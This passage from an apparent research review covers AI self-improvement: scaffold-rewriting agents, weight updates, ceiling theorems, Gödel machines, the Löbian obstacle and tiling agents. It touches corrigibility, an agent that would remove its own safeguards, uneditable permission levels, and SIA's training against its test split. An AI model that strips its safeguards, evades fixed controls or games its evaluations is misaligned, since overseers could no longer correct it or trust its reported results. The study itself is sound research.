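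Kimi K3 is the builder throughout, and the planner never edits anything. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), one frozen model both solves tasks and edits the scaffold it runs in. After each batch of tasks, the model receives the results and is asked to improve the scaffold. It then runs in the edited scaffold for the next batch and the next editing session, seven times in all. A careless edit in the second session can therefore hamper the third, and a good one can help it. Edits to the planner never change Kimi K3, so they cannot make it better or worse at editing. Both experiments are "scaffold evolution with frozen weights", so a description of what changed would not distinguish them.

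The gains depend heavily on the model. The Darwin Agent Team tried 15 combinations of model and benchmark and raised scores by an average of 14.5 percentage points by changing only the scaffold. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based world, a small Qwen model gained 44.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. One explanation is that a good scaffold corrects mistakes that a stronger model doesn't make.

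Some of these gains may also come from trying many scaffolds rather than from finding a better one. If a system tries thirty scaffolds on a set of tasks and reports the best score on those same tasks, that score may be due to luck. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) therefore compares scaffold rewriting with repeated sampling and repeated revision under the same budget. Another safeguard is to test on new tasks, where the gains that Tian and colleagues found did persist.

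### Updating the weights during use

Unlike all the methods so far, *test-time training* adjusts the model's weights while the model is working on a task, for instance by training on examples similar to the one at hand. *HarnessTTT* (2026) lists two systems for scientific discovery, TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, that train a model on its own attempts at a problem. The answer then comes from a changed model, and the change lasts if someone saves the new weights. To the user this can look like more search, since they wait longer and get a better answer.

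Training can also move a gain from the scaffold into the weights. After improving the scaffold, Tian and colleagues collected successful runs and trained the models on them using LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of every weight. Back in its original scaffold, the trained 4B model scored 0.29 on the unseen tasks, almost as much as the untrained model had scored with the improved scaffold. With both the training and the improved scaffold, it scored 0.38. The trained 9B model did just as well in its original scaffold as in the improved one. As a control, they trained an add-on on runs with shuffled answers. This made the models worse, so the content of the runs mattered, not just the extra training.

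The transfer didn't work on one web-browsing benchmark. The improved scaffold helped there by showing the model two pages of history instead of one, and training added no further gain. This makes sense, since training can teach a model what to write but can't supply a page that the scaffold leaves out.

Training can also happen in rounds, with each updated model gathering the experience for the next update. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) reports ten such rounds with two Qwen models. Both improved substantially at ALFWorld, though not in every round, while their performance on a question-answering task barely changed. In a limited sense, each model built its successor, because its own behavior supplied the training material.

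### SIA

SIA changes both the scaffold and the weights in one loop. The agent that does the tasks runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A second agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the full log of each run and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train gpt-oss-120b. In the reported experiments, it rewrote the scaffold until progress stalled, then switched to training.

| Task (higher is better) | Start | Scaffold only | Scaffold and weights | Previous best |
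|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench: pick the right one of 191 Chinese criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| TriMul: write fast code for a step in protein-structure prediction | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Denoising: recover gene activity from patchy data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The most striking result is on TriMul, where scaffold changes barely helped but training cut the running time from 12,483 microseconds to 1,017. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that weight updates build an intuition for the domain "that no prompt or scaffold can instil".

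That conclusion is too strong. In the denoising task, the improvement that came with training included a two-line step that rounds the results to non-negative whole numbers. Those two lines could have gone in the scaffold, so their absence shows a limit of the scaffold search rather than of scaffolds. Hebbar and colleagues also report no run with training alone, so the table can't show how much the scaffold still mattered after training. And they describe the LawBench training attempts as scripts run against the test split, which was also used to measure the final 70.1%. If that description is accurate, the model trained on feedback from the same data used to score it.

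SIA updates an agent's scaffold and weights but doesn't produce a new builder. The trained gpt-oss-120b goes back to classifying charges or writing fast code, and the same Claude model makes every change. As future work, Hebbar and colleagues suggest training the part that chooses between scaffold and weight updates, which they rightly say would make the loop "genuinely recursive".

### A-Evolve-Training

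In A-Evolve-Training, coding agents did work that usually takes a research team weeks. The task was *post-training*, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The agents had to improve a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA for a public competition on logic puzzles.

Each round began with eight identical agents. One repeated the baseline to measure how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explored a different idea, such as a new mix of training data. They edited the training code, launched the runs, fixed failures and wrote up the results. A separate agent then compared the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round, following fixed rules it could not edit.

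The system's public leaderboard score rose from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86 over four rounds. The best human entry had 0.87, and the system placed 8th of roughly 4,000. In the third round, its score on its own internal test jumped from 0.84 to 0.93 while the leaderboard score hardly changed. The agent in charge of the instructions concluded that the internal test was no longer a good guide. It told the next workers to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score, and this worked.

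Shi and colleagues started every round from the same base model and the same human-checked code because, in an earlier version, agents had built on each other's half-finished work. Random variation had piled up along with the intended changes until nobody could tell which changes had helped. Instructions and a list of dead ends accumulated over the four rounds, but no trained model became the starting point for the next one, and the trained Nemotron model never replaced the agents that trained it. To turn this into a lineage, someone would have to run the next round's workers on the improved model and see whether they did better.

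Shi and colleagues are fairly careful about what they claim. They describe their work as one campaign on one base model and one benchmark, and nobody has replicated it. Their "held-out" score calls for some caution, because the system read the leaderboard after every round and treated it as the final authority. They also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters but had no human result to compare with, so those runs only show that the process works at those sizes.

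Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* described the gains as modest and quoted Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, who called the idea of AIs producing better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense". Bentley argues that such a system would have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. A-Evolve-Training automates one kind of training, though for a different model. His other requirements are a good objection to unlimited improvement, but a weaker one to a handful of generations, which can run on existing hardware.

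Smaller results suggest that the skill is still patchy. In *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent trained a small Gemma model for GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. The first attempt scored zero, so the agent changed the format of the training data. The final model got 30.13% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### The ceiling argument

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that an agent whose weights never change can't keep improving forever, but that it may improve less predictably than people expect. They write the agent as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the scaffold, the same pair as (θ, Σ).

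Let V₀ be the quality of an agent's first draft, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ηₜ be the expected gain in round t. Suppose that the quality can never exceed some ceiling B. Then after any number of rounds,

η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₜ ≤ B − V₀

because the gains can't add up to more than the room that was left at the start. If every gain is positive and their total stays finite however long the process runs, the gains must shrink toward zero. The proof needs nothing about AI.

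To apply this to an agent that rewrites its scaffold, they add two assumptions:

- **M1:** Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent is able to make, with the weights untouched.
- **M2:** For given weights W there is a best quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can construct will exceed.

If M1 holds, a new tool may raise the ceiling for today's scaffold, and the gains may grow again for a while. If M2 holds, improvement ends at or before V*(W), and going further requires changing the weights or the model's architecture. So improvement with frozen weights must end somewhere, but it may not slow down smoothly first, which is why Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want auditors to watch the scaffold too.

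In an example with invented numbers, an agent starts at 0.20 under a ceiling of 0.50 and closes half the remaining gap each round. After three rounds, it writes itself a tool that raises the ceiling to 0.60.

| Round | Score without the tool | Gain | Score with the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.463 | 0.038 | 0.463 | 0.038 |
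| 4 | 0.481 | 0.019 | 0.531 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.566 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.583 | 0.017 |

The agent passes 0.50 in the fourth round, with a gain almost twice the previous one, although it would have been reasonable to predict from the first three rounds that it never would. Progress then slows again. Further tools could produce another such jump, but if V*(W) is 0.60, no tool will get the agent past that.

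### Why escape needs a scale without a top

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that a system escapes diminishing returns if its gain in every round stays above some fixed positive amount. No system can do this on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that starts at 0.20 and gains 0.05 per round reaches 1 after sixteen rounds and can't improve further, even if it retrains its weights every night. Escape only makes sense on a scale with no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program can process per second. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on the scale being bounded.

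Whether an agent's improvement levels off can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an agent halves its error rate every round, so that its score goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on. Its gains in score shrink toward zero, as the theorem requires, but the number of times it has halved its errors rises by one every round, without limit. For a task where a rare error is a disaster, the number of halvings may well be the more informative measure.

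Escape doesn't strictly require a steady gain, although Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say it does. Shrinking gains lead to a limit only if they shrink fast enough. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, yet their sum eventually passes any number, though it takes 12,367 rounds to pass 10.

A scale that stops at 1 guarantees some limit, so M2 is interesting only if V*(W) lies well below the top or the scale has no top. M2 also depends on which scaffolds count. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues exclude a scaffold that can write to W, as in SEAL, but a scaffold can contain trained parts without changing W. In SIA's work on LawBench, the rewritten scaffold included a conventional text classifier, which is a small trained model, while the weights of gpt-oss-120b stayed frozen. Taken literally, "any scaffold the model can construct" would include one that trains a large new model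 and sends it all the questions. V*(W) would then depend at least as much on the agent's data, hardware and permissions as on W.

### The evidence for a ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for signs of levelling off in two sets of data. The first comes from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. A coding agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs, with two Claude models, three kinds of feedback and five repeats of each combination, for a total of 1,650 runs. With the weaker model, Haiku, the best score so far rose by an average of 0.097 in the first round of revision, 0.036 in the second and 0.033 in the third. With the stronger model, Sonnet, the average gains were 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029.

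These numbers fit the theorem, but they would probably look much the same without any ceiling, because the easier bugs are fixed first, which leaves harder ones for later rounds. The loop also stopped as soon as a bug was fixed and counted every remaining round as a gain of zero. The choice of model mattered far more than the rounds did. Sonnet solved 85 to 89% of the tasks and Haiku 44 to 49%, with a task counting as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed.

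The second set covers 401 sessions in which developers at a software company worked with AI tools. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved batch of changes), the amount of changed code fell as the session went on. On average, each commit changed about 0.77 times as much code as the one before. The figure was about 0.86 in a comparison group of 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so editing in general seems to start with big changes and move on to polishing. Sessions with a more capable Claude model did not keep more of the code they wrote, although the theory had led Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues to expect that they would.

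They say that the data can't identify the cause and that nobody has measured M1 or M2. They describe an experiment that could decide the matter, but they did not run it. It would keep the model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. For each scaffold, it would record the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share doesn't rise from one scaffold to the next, the hypothesis fails, because the better scaffolds would only be helping the agent solve the same tasks sooner.

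Tian and colleagues came close to this by keeping the weights fixed and changing only the scaffold. The score of their 4B model nearly doubled, but this is weak evidence for M1. Most of the gain came from finishing plans more often, and a model that finishes more often may not be able to do anything it couldn't already do on a lucky attempt. Their plateau is also weak evidence for M2. The loop never reduced the number of plans that were complete but poor, and Tian and colleagues trace this partly to the report that Kimi K3 received, which never tallied the scorer's reasons for marking plans down. A better report might have raised the plateau with the same weights.

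## Proving in advance that a successor can be trusted

An agent that has rewritten its scaffold or trained a new model must decide whether to let the new version take over. Tests can inform that decision, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include, whereas a mathematical proof could cover every situation. Theorists pursued this idea well before language models could write usable code. They found that such proofs take far too much computation for a real agent to find, and that some of the most useful ones do not exist.

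### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine takes the idea furthest. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas of 1931 inspired it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for ways to rewrite the whole program, including itself.

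The programmer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and costs, and whatever anyone knows about the environment. The axioms also define a utility function. Typically this is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time t until the end of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(end)]

The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates a candidate rewrite together with a proof about it.
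2. It builds the proof using a handful of instructions that permit only correct steps, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference. A finished proof therefore needs no separate check.
3. If the proof ends in the *target theorem*, the machine runs the rewrite. The target theorem states that making this rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is.

The comparison in step 3 includes the value of waiting, because a program left unchanged would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. A rewrite passes only if it is provably better than leaving the program unchanged. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, its resources and its initial search strategy. But a machine with wrong axioms about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

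Schmidhuber also describes two limits on the machine. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, so some good rewrites may have no proof. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss rewrites whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber thinks the first limit should not worry anyone, because people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems wrong, since people adopt improvements without proof all the time, usually because they tried them and they worked.

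### Why real agents can't find the proofs

Ten years later, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine and identified the initial proof searcher as the main obstacle. Either the programmer supplies very powerful axioms, which takes tremendous foresight, or the search is probably intractable. Trying all possible proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and a useful proof about a real program would be much longer. Schmidhuber's searcher avoids some of this work by testing short programs that print proofs. This helps when a short program can print a long proof, but the proof of a given improvement may not have such a program.

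A language-model agent would have trouble even setting up such a proof. Suppose a coding agent considers adding "run the tests before you finish" to its standing instructions. To prove that this raises its expected utility, it would need axioms about its users and the tasks they will send. It would also have to derive how billions of weights respond to the extra line. That derivation exists in principle, because the model's arithmetic is fully specified. In practice, people learn how a model responds to an input by running it, and a thousand runs give a statistic about a thousand inputs rather than a proof about all inputs. The Darwin and Mendel Gödel Machines therefore keep the name of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replace the proof with benchmark tests.

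Some recent theory still relies on proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aligns a scheme for introspective self-improvement with the Gödel machine so that the guarantee of optimality carries over. It does this by adding an axiom system and a utility function as read-only data from outside, so someone still has to write the axioms.

### From "it proved the action good" to "the action is good"

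Even with unlimited computing power to search for proofs, the builder would face a second difficulty. A proof that a rewrite is good has to cover everything the new version will do, including any further rewrites it makes based on its own proofs. The builder therefore has to establish in advance that those proofs will lead to good actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff isolated this problem in their 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety.

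In their setting, the builder and the successor both reason in the same formal system T, which contains ordinary arithmetic. Let G be the statement that the goal is achieved, and let Prov(φ) mean that T proves the statement φ. The builder has a strict criterion for action, which is to do something only if it has a proof in T that doing it leads to G. The successor follows the same criterion. The builder can read the successor's code, so it can prove the following in T:

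(1) For every action b, if the successor does b, then Prov("if the successor does b, then G").

Starting the successor is itself an action, so the builder needs a proof that it leads to G. Assuming the successor is bound to do something, this comes down to proving:

(2) For every action b, if the successor does b, then G.

To get from (1) to (2), suppose the successor does b. By (1), T proves that b leads to G. Whatever T proves is true, so b does lead to G. The argument looks sound, but its middle step relies on a principle that does not appear in (1):

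(3) Prov(φ) → φ

Here φ stands for "if the successor does b, then G". T can't prove (3) in general, even though (3) seems to add nothing new, since the builder already accepts every theorem it derives in T.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the reason in 1955, while answering a question about sentences that assert their own provability. His theorem is:

If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

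In other words, T can vouch for its proofs of φ only if it already proves φ. The argument uses a self-referential sentence, which logicians construct with much the same trick as a quine. The steps below follow the derivation that Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives in symbols:

1. Suppose that T proves Prov(φ) → φ.
2. Construct a sentence ψ that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ", that is, ψ ↔ (Prov(ψ) → φ).
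3. Suppose for a moment that T proves ψ. Then, by the equivalence, T proves Prov(ψ) → φ. T also proves Prov(ψ), because checking a proof is a finite computation that T can verify. Together these give a proof of φ in T.
4. T can carry out the reasoning in step 3 itself, so T proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ).
5. Combining this with step 1, T proves Prov(ψ) → φ.
6. This is exactly what ψ is equivalent to, so T proves ψ, and therefore also Prov(ψ).
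7. From steps 5 and 6, T proves φ.

The builder can therefore use (3) for an action b only if it has already proved that b leads to G. It would have to work through every action the successor might take before starting it, which would leave little need for a successor. This problem is the *Löbian obstacle*. *Tiling Agents*, a LessWrong reference entry, describes the missing trust as a formal proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true.

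Adding (3) to T as an axiom makes things worse. By Löb's theorem, a system that contains (3) for its own proofs and for every φ proves every φ, including false statements such as 0 = 1.

### Two registers, and a successor nobody can predict

A small example shows the obstacle's effect. Suppose a computer stores two numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12, and the successor can either name the larger one or stay silent. A right answer earns $20, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and silence earns nothing. The successor names a number only if it has proved in T that the number is right.

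The builder can work out for itself that the right answer is 6, because the numbers are 2 and 6. But it can't prove from the successor's criterion alone that the successor won't answer 7. The successor answers 7 only if T proves that 7 is right. T also proves that 7 is wrong, so T would then be inconsistent. To rule out the answer 7 in this way, the builder would have to prove in T that T is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that. The builder therefore can't prove that it won't lose $1,000, and if it acts only on proof, it must leave the successor switched off and accept $0.

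Someone who weighed the odds would start the successor. If q is the probability of a wrong answer and the successor is sure to answer, starting it earns 20(1 − q) − 1,000q dollars on average. This is positive whenever q is below 1/51, or about 2%, and few mathematicians would put the chance that arithmetic is inconsistent anywhere near that high.

In such a small case, the builder can instead run the successor's search for a proof one step at a time and watch it stop at 6, and T can verify the finished computation. But then the builder has predicted exactly what the successor will do, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle* rules out as a general basis for trust. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that an author can't work out in detail what a much more intelligent character would do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport,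 2025) restates it as a requirement that theorems allow for a builder that can't predict the successor's actions and has to reason about its general properties instead.

The programmers of chess programs could expect them to beat strong players without knowing which moves they would make, because the programmers knew how the programs chose moves. Anyone who could predict every move could play as well as the program. An agent that builds a successor is usually in the same position, because it builds the successor to work out things it hasn't worked out itself.

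### Why trust runs out

A builder can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system than the builder's. Let T₀ be the original system, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "everything T₀ proves is true". Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the new axiom covers proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁. A builder that reasons in T₁ can therefore infer (2) from (1) for a successor that reasons in T₀.

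But a successor that reasons in T₀ can't approve another agent that reasons in T₀. To allow more generations, the first builder has to start with a stronger system, such as T₂ or T₃, where each system has an extra axiom stating that the one below it can be trusted. A builder in T₃ can approve a successor in T₂, which can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T₀. The last of these can build only agents with a system weaker than T₀, so starting with a stronger system only postpones the end. Logicians can extend the series past all the finite levels, to a system that establishes that every Tₙ can be trusted. But an agent using that system has to choose a particular Tₙ for its successor, and each generation after that must again use a weaker system than the one before.

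An engineer might find this tolerable, since a lineage that needs ten generations can start at T₁₀, and writing down the axioms for T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ is hardly more work. Later agents would also lose little by having weaker axioms, because ordinary programming rarely depends on such strong ones. But if self-modification counts as building a successor, each change uses up a level, and an agent that edits itself constantly must start with many. A more serious problem is that the limit is unrelated to the agents' quality. The hundredth agent may be better at everything than the first, yet it can approve fewer generations after it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a design that *tiles*, meaning one whose agents can approve successors of the same design without limit, as identical tiles can cover a floor of any size.

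### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

The builder could add an exception to its own criterion that allows it to start any successor using the same criterion and the same system T. The design would then tile, but only because the exception permits it, and the builder would not have shown that starting the successor leads to G. The exception would also prevent the lineage from ever improving its logic and would exclude equally safe successors that use a different criterion.

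A builder could also check each of its successor's proofs instead of trusting the successor in general. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine learns only that A is provable, and Löb's theorem stops it from concluding that A is true. The machine has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed. Checking a proof is normally much easier than finding it, so this works as long as the assistant only thinks and the machine takes all the actions. It fails if the proof is too long to check, and it requires the machine to keep running and to approve every action.

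Weaver then considers allowing the machine to act on "A is provable" as well as on A. This deals with the assistant and with proofs too long to write out. But the machine may be able to prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Either half should be enough to permit the action, but the amended rule doesn't permit it. A similar gap appears when the machine can show that every case of a general statement is provable but can't prove the statement itself.

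Weaver's own solution adds a new notion to the formal system, *assertible*, which roughly means that a perfect rational justification exists. The extended system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. It has no axiom that whatever is assertible is true, because that would bring back the contradictions. Weaver then adds a rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". This resolves the cases above. He also proves that the solution is safe in the sense that, if the axioms of the original system are true, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

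That condition requires more than consistency. Weaver's example is ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, but once extended it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so every statement becomes assertible, and Weaver's rule would permit every action. An agent could use a consistent system for years without meeting a contradiction and still not be protected from this failure.

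Building a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the builder has to approve all of its future judgments at once. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of endless lineages in which each agent can justify starting the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver calls them clever but nonstandard, and he suspects that any solution must be. In his own version, the first agent doesn't have to prove that its action leads to G, only that it leads to

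"it is assertible that it is assertible that … G"

with κ₁ repetitions of "it is assertible that". The second agent needs κ₂ repetitions, the third needs κ₃, and so on, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on forever. When the first agent reasons about what the second has proved, moving from "provable" to "assertible" adds one repetition, which brings it to exactly κ₁.

If the κ's were ordinary whole numbers, they would count down to zero as before, but Weaver leaves their values open. Any finite number of these equations can hold for ordinary numbers, so no contradiction arises, even though no ordinary numbers satisfy all of them together. The lineage can therefore go on forever. However, no agent in it ever proves that its actions lead to G. Each agent proves only a weaker statement, with an unspecified number of layers between it and G.

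Ahrenbach changes the logic instead. Step 3 of Löb's argument depends on the fact that if T proves something, it also proves that it proves it. In logics of belief the corresponding assumption is *positive introspection*, which means that whoever believes something also believes that they believe it. Ahrenbach shows that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief fall into contradiction once they admit self-referential sentences. He offers two that avoid Löb's theorem by giving up positive introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. This is a plausible description of people. It is less useful for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's builder, because a program that searches for proofs can always check the ones it finds, and T can verify the check. Ahrenbach also doesn't model an agent that builds another. (He mentions that Andrew Critch put a bounded version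 of Löb's theorem to constructive use, in programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate too.)

### Trust as not wanting to modify the other agent

The gambler with the two registers avoided the obstacle by settling for a high probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic design tiles. Demski and colleagues try to fill this gap, but present their results as mathematical sketches.

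One definition of trust does not mention proof. An agent *trusts* another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the opportunity. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications. The two agents can also be the same agent at different moments, and a set of properties *tiles* if the earlier agent trusts the later one. For example, an agent that would remove its own safeguards if it could does not trust its later self in this sense.

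The formal agent has a *policy*, which assigns an action to every observation it might make, including the contents of its memory. Some actions are *self-modifying*, meaning that they force the policy to give a particular response to some other observation. Demski and colleagues compare each policy that contains self-modifying actions with its *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behavior without self-modification. For example, if the original policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the effective policy has the robot pretend to solder and then behave as the rewired robot would have.

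The agent must have no reason to restrict its own future choices. Ordinary decision theories don't meet this requirement, as a thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging* shows. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $100, but only to an agent that would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it has seen will refuse. Such an agent therefore has a good reason to modify itself before the toss so that it will pay.

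*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes that reason. A UDT agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility. The other, UDT 1.0, chooses separately for each observation, picking the action with the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs.

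The theorem for UDT 1.1 makes one assumption, called Policy Fairness, that a policy's utility depends only on its effective behavior. A self-modifying policy then has the same utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in a single calculation has no later self to trust. Deciding everything at once is also unrealistic, since a powerful agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

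Policy Fairness is also a stronger assumption than it appears. It sensibly excludes environments that penalize an agent for the programming language it runs on, but it also implies that a faster program is worth no more than a slower one with the same behavior. An agent that satisfies Policy Fairness therefore has no incentive to rewrite its code for speed, although speed is one of the main reasons real agents rewrite their code. The Gödel machine's utility function accounts for the computation used for this reason.

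### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better because it makes each choice while uncertain about the others, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture.

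Let p be the probability, in the agent's view, that its other choice is red, and suppose that p doesn't depend on which button it presses now. Pressing red is worth 5p dollars on average, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − p). Red is better when

5p > 10(1 − p), that is, when p > 2/3.

At p = 0.8, for example, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green is worth $2. Red is then the best choice each time, given what the agent expects to press the other time. So the agent may press red twice and collect $5, although pressing green twice would have earned it $10.

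This agent would modify itself if it could. Pressing green now and forcing its other choice to be green would get it $10 for certain, so UDT 1.0 does not tile here.

The second theorem excludes such cases by adding an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action in that policy, taken alone, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action. The agent with the buttons violates this assumption because pressing green both times is the better policy, but each press of green looks worse than pressing red.

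With both assumptions, the proof is short. Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action in some situation. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the action this version takes in the same situation must look at least as good as the self-modifying one, and that action is not self-modifying. This contradicts the supposition.

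Demski and colleagues themselves complain that the theorem relies too heavily on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because of how it makes decisions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how an agent could come to trust itself.

A third theorem tries to do better by having the agent reason about its own decision rule. Its assumptions are more detailed:

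- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force a further self-modification.
- A self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless lookalike would be if the policy already contained the forced response.
- The agent knows that its choices come from the UDT 1.0 rule, though not which choices they will be.
- It expects the best choice in one situation to remain the best when it also chooses well in the other.
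- It values "I will take whatever action turns out best" at least as highly as it values the best action itself.

Forcing a later choice is then never better than leaving it open. The most the agent could do is force the action it judges best, which it already expects to take. This is close to how people trust their future selves, and it doesn't require the agent to predict what it will do. But the last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The restriction on self-modification is also severe, since a real edit to an agent's control code may change its response to thousands of inputs. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this restriction considerably, though perhaps not completely.

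All three theorems show only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so. Theorems of this kind would also give the same guarantee for an agent with a bad goal.

The agents in these theorems also have unlimited time to think, apart from what the assumptions leave open. To remove this idealization, Demski and colleagues turn to *logical induction*, a 2016 theory of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. Such a reasoner starts with more or less arbitrary beliefs and improves them as it computes. This fits poorly with UDT, which has the agent act on its original beliefs. The agent should ignore what it has since learned when a prior commitment would have been beneficial, as in counterfactual mugging, but it should not keep acting on early mistakes in arithmetic. Demski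 and colleagues suggest conditions that might separate the two cases, and conjecture that some version of them would support a more realistic theorem.

### Does any of this apply to learned systems?

The original argument depends on the builder being able to read the successor's criterion for action in its code. In a language-model agent, the builder can read only the scaffold's code, which typically contains no rule about proofs. The weights mostly determine the agent's actions, and nobody can read a criterion in them. The builder therefore cannot establish (1), so Löb's theorem, which blocks the step from (1) to (2), does not apply. The Löbian obstacle does not stop a coding agent from writing a successor.

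This objection seems right about current agents, but the theory still has uses. Someone who argues that a successor is safe because it reasons the same way as its builder is relying on an informal version of (3). Löb's theorem shows that this argument doesn't become a proof even when both agents reason flawlessly, which language models don't. The proof-based approach can also apply to part of an agent. Developers could put a gate in the control code that carries out certain actions only if the model supplies a valid proof that they meet a formal condition. The gate is ordinary software, so developers can prove things about its behavior whatever the weights contain. It is useful only if someone can state the condition formally, which is feasible for "this program never writes outside its own folder" but not for "this program does what the user would want".

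Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of expected utility instead of proof, which also lets the theory cover any pair of agents with preferences about modification, including people and AI systems. Whether a person can trust an AI system then depends on whether people who know how it works would have reason to wish it different. Whether an AI system trusts people depends on whether it would leave them free to modify it or shut it down, which is the problem of corrigibility.

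The tiling theorems cover agents that maximize expected utility by an exact rule, and nobody has shown that a trained language model works this way. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems are far from yielding significant practical advice. For now, the theory is more useful for finding flaws in arguments for trust than for certifying a particular successor.

### Would a level that the agent can't edit be enough?

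Other critics accept the problem but think developers could avoid it more easily by keeping one level of the system fixed, such as the training procedure or the code that enforces permissions, and letting the agent change everything below it. The agent could still become very capable, and nobody would need a theorem about agents that rewrite themselves completely. Weaver similarly suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. A-Evolve-Training had a modest version of this, in which the agent that rewrote the other agents' instructions had to follow rules it couldn't edit.

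For present systems this is probably the more practical approach. It replaces a proof about every possible successor with the more ordinary job of protecting some files and checking the code in them. It has at least four weaknesses, however:

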